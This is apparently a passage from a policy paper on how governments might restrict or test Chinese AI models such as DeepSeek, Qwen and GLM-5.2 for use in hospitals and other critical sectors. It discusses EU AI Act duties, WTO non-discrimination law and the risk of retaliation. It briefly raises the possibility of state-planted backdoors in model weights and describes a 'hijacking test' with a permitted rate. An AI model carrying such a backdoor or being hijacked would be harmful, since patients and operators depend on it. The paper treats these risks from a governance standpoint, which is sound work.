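The Chinese model that the hospital runs itself does best under standard contract terms. The American developer could match it by letting a European host run a fixed version whose traffic the developer can't read, with a second model as backup. DeepSeek could in principle do the same. An American open-weight model on the hospital's own servers would meet the same three requirements as GLM-5.2.

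The rule works well if the government mainly fears leaks, sudden updates and cut-offs. If it fears that Beijing has planted something in the weights, admitting GLM-5.2 to Level 3 will seem reckless. The government could add a requirement that no state can secretly order the developer to alter a model. Chinese developers would probably all fail that requirement, however well their models did in testing, and the rule would start to resemble a country-of-origin ban.

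### Existing rules that governments could build on

The EU's AI Act is the strongest legal basis for applying the same safety criteria to every supplier. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, the developer must also run adversarial tests, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can examine a model, fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and order it to withdraw the model from the market.

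A model can spread around the world and still fall below the threshold for the strictest duties. Training usually takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of training data. DeepSeek-V3, the base of R1, used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. The strictest duties don't apply to a model this size unless the Commission designates it. The Act also exempts open-source models below the systemic-risk tier from some of the documentation. It regulates models mainly by their power, while a hospital has to consider how it will use the model.

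Regulators outside the EU have less existing law to build on. Of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues mapped in 20 jurisdictions, only 22% were in binding law, and no jurisdiction except the EU required developers to have their models evaluated. Most binding duties fall on companies that use or buy AI and already answer to a regulator for other reasons. The sample rule would bind these same companies, so a bank supervisor or health regulator could adopt much of it without a new AI law. But almost every evaluation body in the study lacked the power to act on its findings, so the regulator would have to act on them itself.

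The study also reports an argument that European rules may not protect other countries, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give the full paperwork only to European customers. Those countries would have to demand the test results themselves or recognise Europe's.

Governments can already agree on tests through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network published its third joint exercise, on testing agents, in July 2025. According to the European Commission, the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part. The network has brought together institutes from Kenya, Singapore, Europe and the United States, and could develop the hijacking test in the sample rule. It has no power to restrict anything, which probably makes it easier for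 governments to join. China was not a founding member. If Chinese researchers could at least comment on the tests, Beijing would find it harder to call them an American invention.

The EU also plans to set up its own centre for evaluating AI, which would start work in 2027 (European Commission, 2026). By the end of 2026, ENISA and the Joint Research Centre were due to finish a platform where energy, finance and health organisations can try AI tools on simulated networks.

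The revision of the EU Cybersecurity Act that the Commission proposed in January 2026 would improve technical certification, but it would also let the EU designate countries that pose cybersecurity concerns and restrict their suppliers in 18 critical sectors. One sign of concern is a law that makes companies report software flaws to the state before anyone is known to have exploited them, as China's does. A supplier could seek an exemption by showing that it had dealt with the risk. The proposal addresses what a state can force a company to do, which tests miss. But a Chinese supplier would be presumed to be a risk and have to show otherwise, while the sample rule would start every supplier with the same test. Huawei protested that excluding suppliers by origin rather than on technical evidence would break the EU's own legal principles and its WTO obligations.

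### What trade law allows

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid a member to treat one foreign country's services worse than another's. If a member has opened a sector to foreign competition, it must also treat foreign suppliers no worse than its own, apart from any limits it listed. A hosted AI model probably counts as a computer service, and the EU and many other rich economies opened that sector long ago. Similar duties cover goods, and a separate agreement on technical regulations bars mandatory product standards that discriminate or restrict trade more than necessary. Lawyers disagree about whether a downloaded model is a good, a service or neither, so it is unclear which rules cover it.

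A ban on Chinese models plainly treats China worse than other countries, so the government would need an exception to WTO rules to defend it. A neutral rule is easier to defend, but it can still discriminate in effect. In 2009 the United States banned flavoured cigarettes, including clove cigarettes, which came mostly from Indonesia, but exempted menthol cigarettes, which were nearly all American. The law named no country, yet in 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that it discriminated against Indonesia, because menthol attracts young smokers much as clove does.

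An AI rule could fail for the same reason. Suppose it excluded DeepSeek's hosted service because the developer could read patients' data, but exempted American services whose developers could also read it. China could compare that exemption to the one for menthol cigarettes. The sample rule is safer because it applies the data requirement to both Chinese and American services, though a panel would also ask whether a less restrictive measure could protect patients equally well.

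A government that lost this argument could claim an exception for privacy, if it applied its rule even-handedly, or for national security. The security exception mainly covers military supplies, nuclear materials and action in a war or another "emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel ruled that it could check whether such an emergency existed, and in 2022 panels rejected the American claim that tariffs on steel and aluminium qualified. Tension with China over chatbots might not qualify as such an emergency either.

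Restrictions on what public bodies buy carry much less legal risk. The WTO's main non-discrimination rules largely exclude government purchasing, and China has not joined the separate WTO agreement that covers it. The sample rule would also bind private power companies and hospitals, so it needs a stronger justification than a ban on official devices would.

The WTO's appeal court stopped working in 2019, so a country that loses a case can often block the result by appealing. But the EU, Japan, Australia and Canada have joined an alternative appeal system that includes China. China could therefore win a binding ruling against any one of them, and permission to retaliate if it ignored the ruling.

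### Do neutral, joint criteria lower the risk of pressure?

The case for such criteria combines neutral rules with joint action, though either is possible without the other. Sweden acted alone and excluded Huawei by name. Finland also acted alone, but its law was neutral. In theory, 20 countries could jointly ban Qwen by name.

A neutral rule helps most when suppliers can comply with it, as DeepSeek did in South Korea. Chinese companies can then keep most of their customers by fixing a fault, so Beijing gains less from making the government back down. Beijing would also find it harder to call a test "discriminatory", the term on which its supply-chain order depends, if some American models had failed it and some Chinese models had passed.

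But Beijing can still treat country-neutral criteria as aimed at China. It held Australia's country-neutral 5G guidance against Canberra for years, and it threatened the EU over a supposedly country-neutral trade instrument before anyone had seen the text. If every Chinese supplier fails, Chinese officials will reasonably suspect that the test was designed to produce that result.

A test also lets Beijing ask for a smaller concession than lifting a ban. A government under pressure can rarely lift a ban without embarrassment, but it can quietly raise the permitted hijacking rate or find that a model passed. Such a small concession may end the dispute, but it also raises q, the chance that the target yields, which makes pressure more attractive. Involving foreign laboratories in the testing and publishing the results would limit this danger, because no single ministry could then change a result.

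Joint action, by contrast, raises K, China's own cost of applying pressure, because China would have more countries to punish. Fifteen identical bans would also raise it. Mertens's finding that countries backed by an international organisation suffer less retaliation also concerns support rather than neutral wording.

Neutral criteria may matter mainly because they make joint action possible. Many Asian governments that would never sign a declaration against Chinese AI could agree on how to measure hijacking. But agreement would take time, and developers release new models every few months. The EU's evaluation centre won't open until 2027. A country that waited for full agreement would have no rule in the meantime, so countries might do better to adopt their own limits now and exchange test results with two or three partners.

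Nobody has measured how much neutral wording or joint action reduces the chance of pressure, but the decision rule's invented example shows how large the reductions would need to be. In that example, a 25% chance of pressure meant an expected loss of $150 million, more than the $100 million the restriction was worth. If neutral wording cuts the chance by a fifth, to 20%, the expected loss is $120 million, which is still too high. If joint action cuts it by another fifth, to 16%, the expected loss is $96 million and the restriction is just worthwhile. But if testing costs the country $10 million, that outweighs the $4 million gain.

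Unlike a ban on Chinese models, neutral criteria also risk American retaliation, because American hosted services could fail the data and continuity requirements. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American technology companies. In the example, even a 1% chance of an American response that cost $600 million would add $6 million to the expected loss, more than the $4 million margin. A transition period would help American suppliers adapt, but Chinese suppliers would have to get the same period for the criteria to stay neutral.

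Chinese models may also meet the criteria. That is a success for a government that only wants safe software in its hospitals. A government that wants less Chinese influence would be tempted to tighten the limits until Qwen failed, and Beijing could then cite the change as proof that the criteria had been a pretext. Such a government should decide before the first test whether it would accept a Chinese model in a hospital. If it wouldn't, it would do better to adopt a narrow country-of-origin ban openly and plan for the retaliation.
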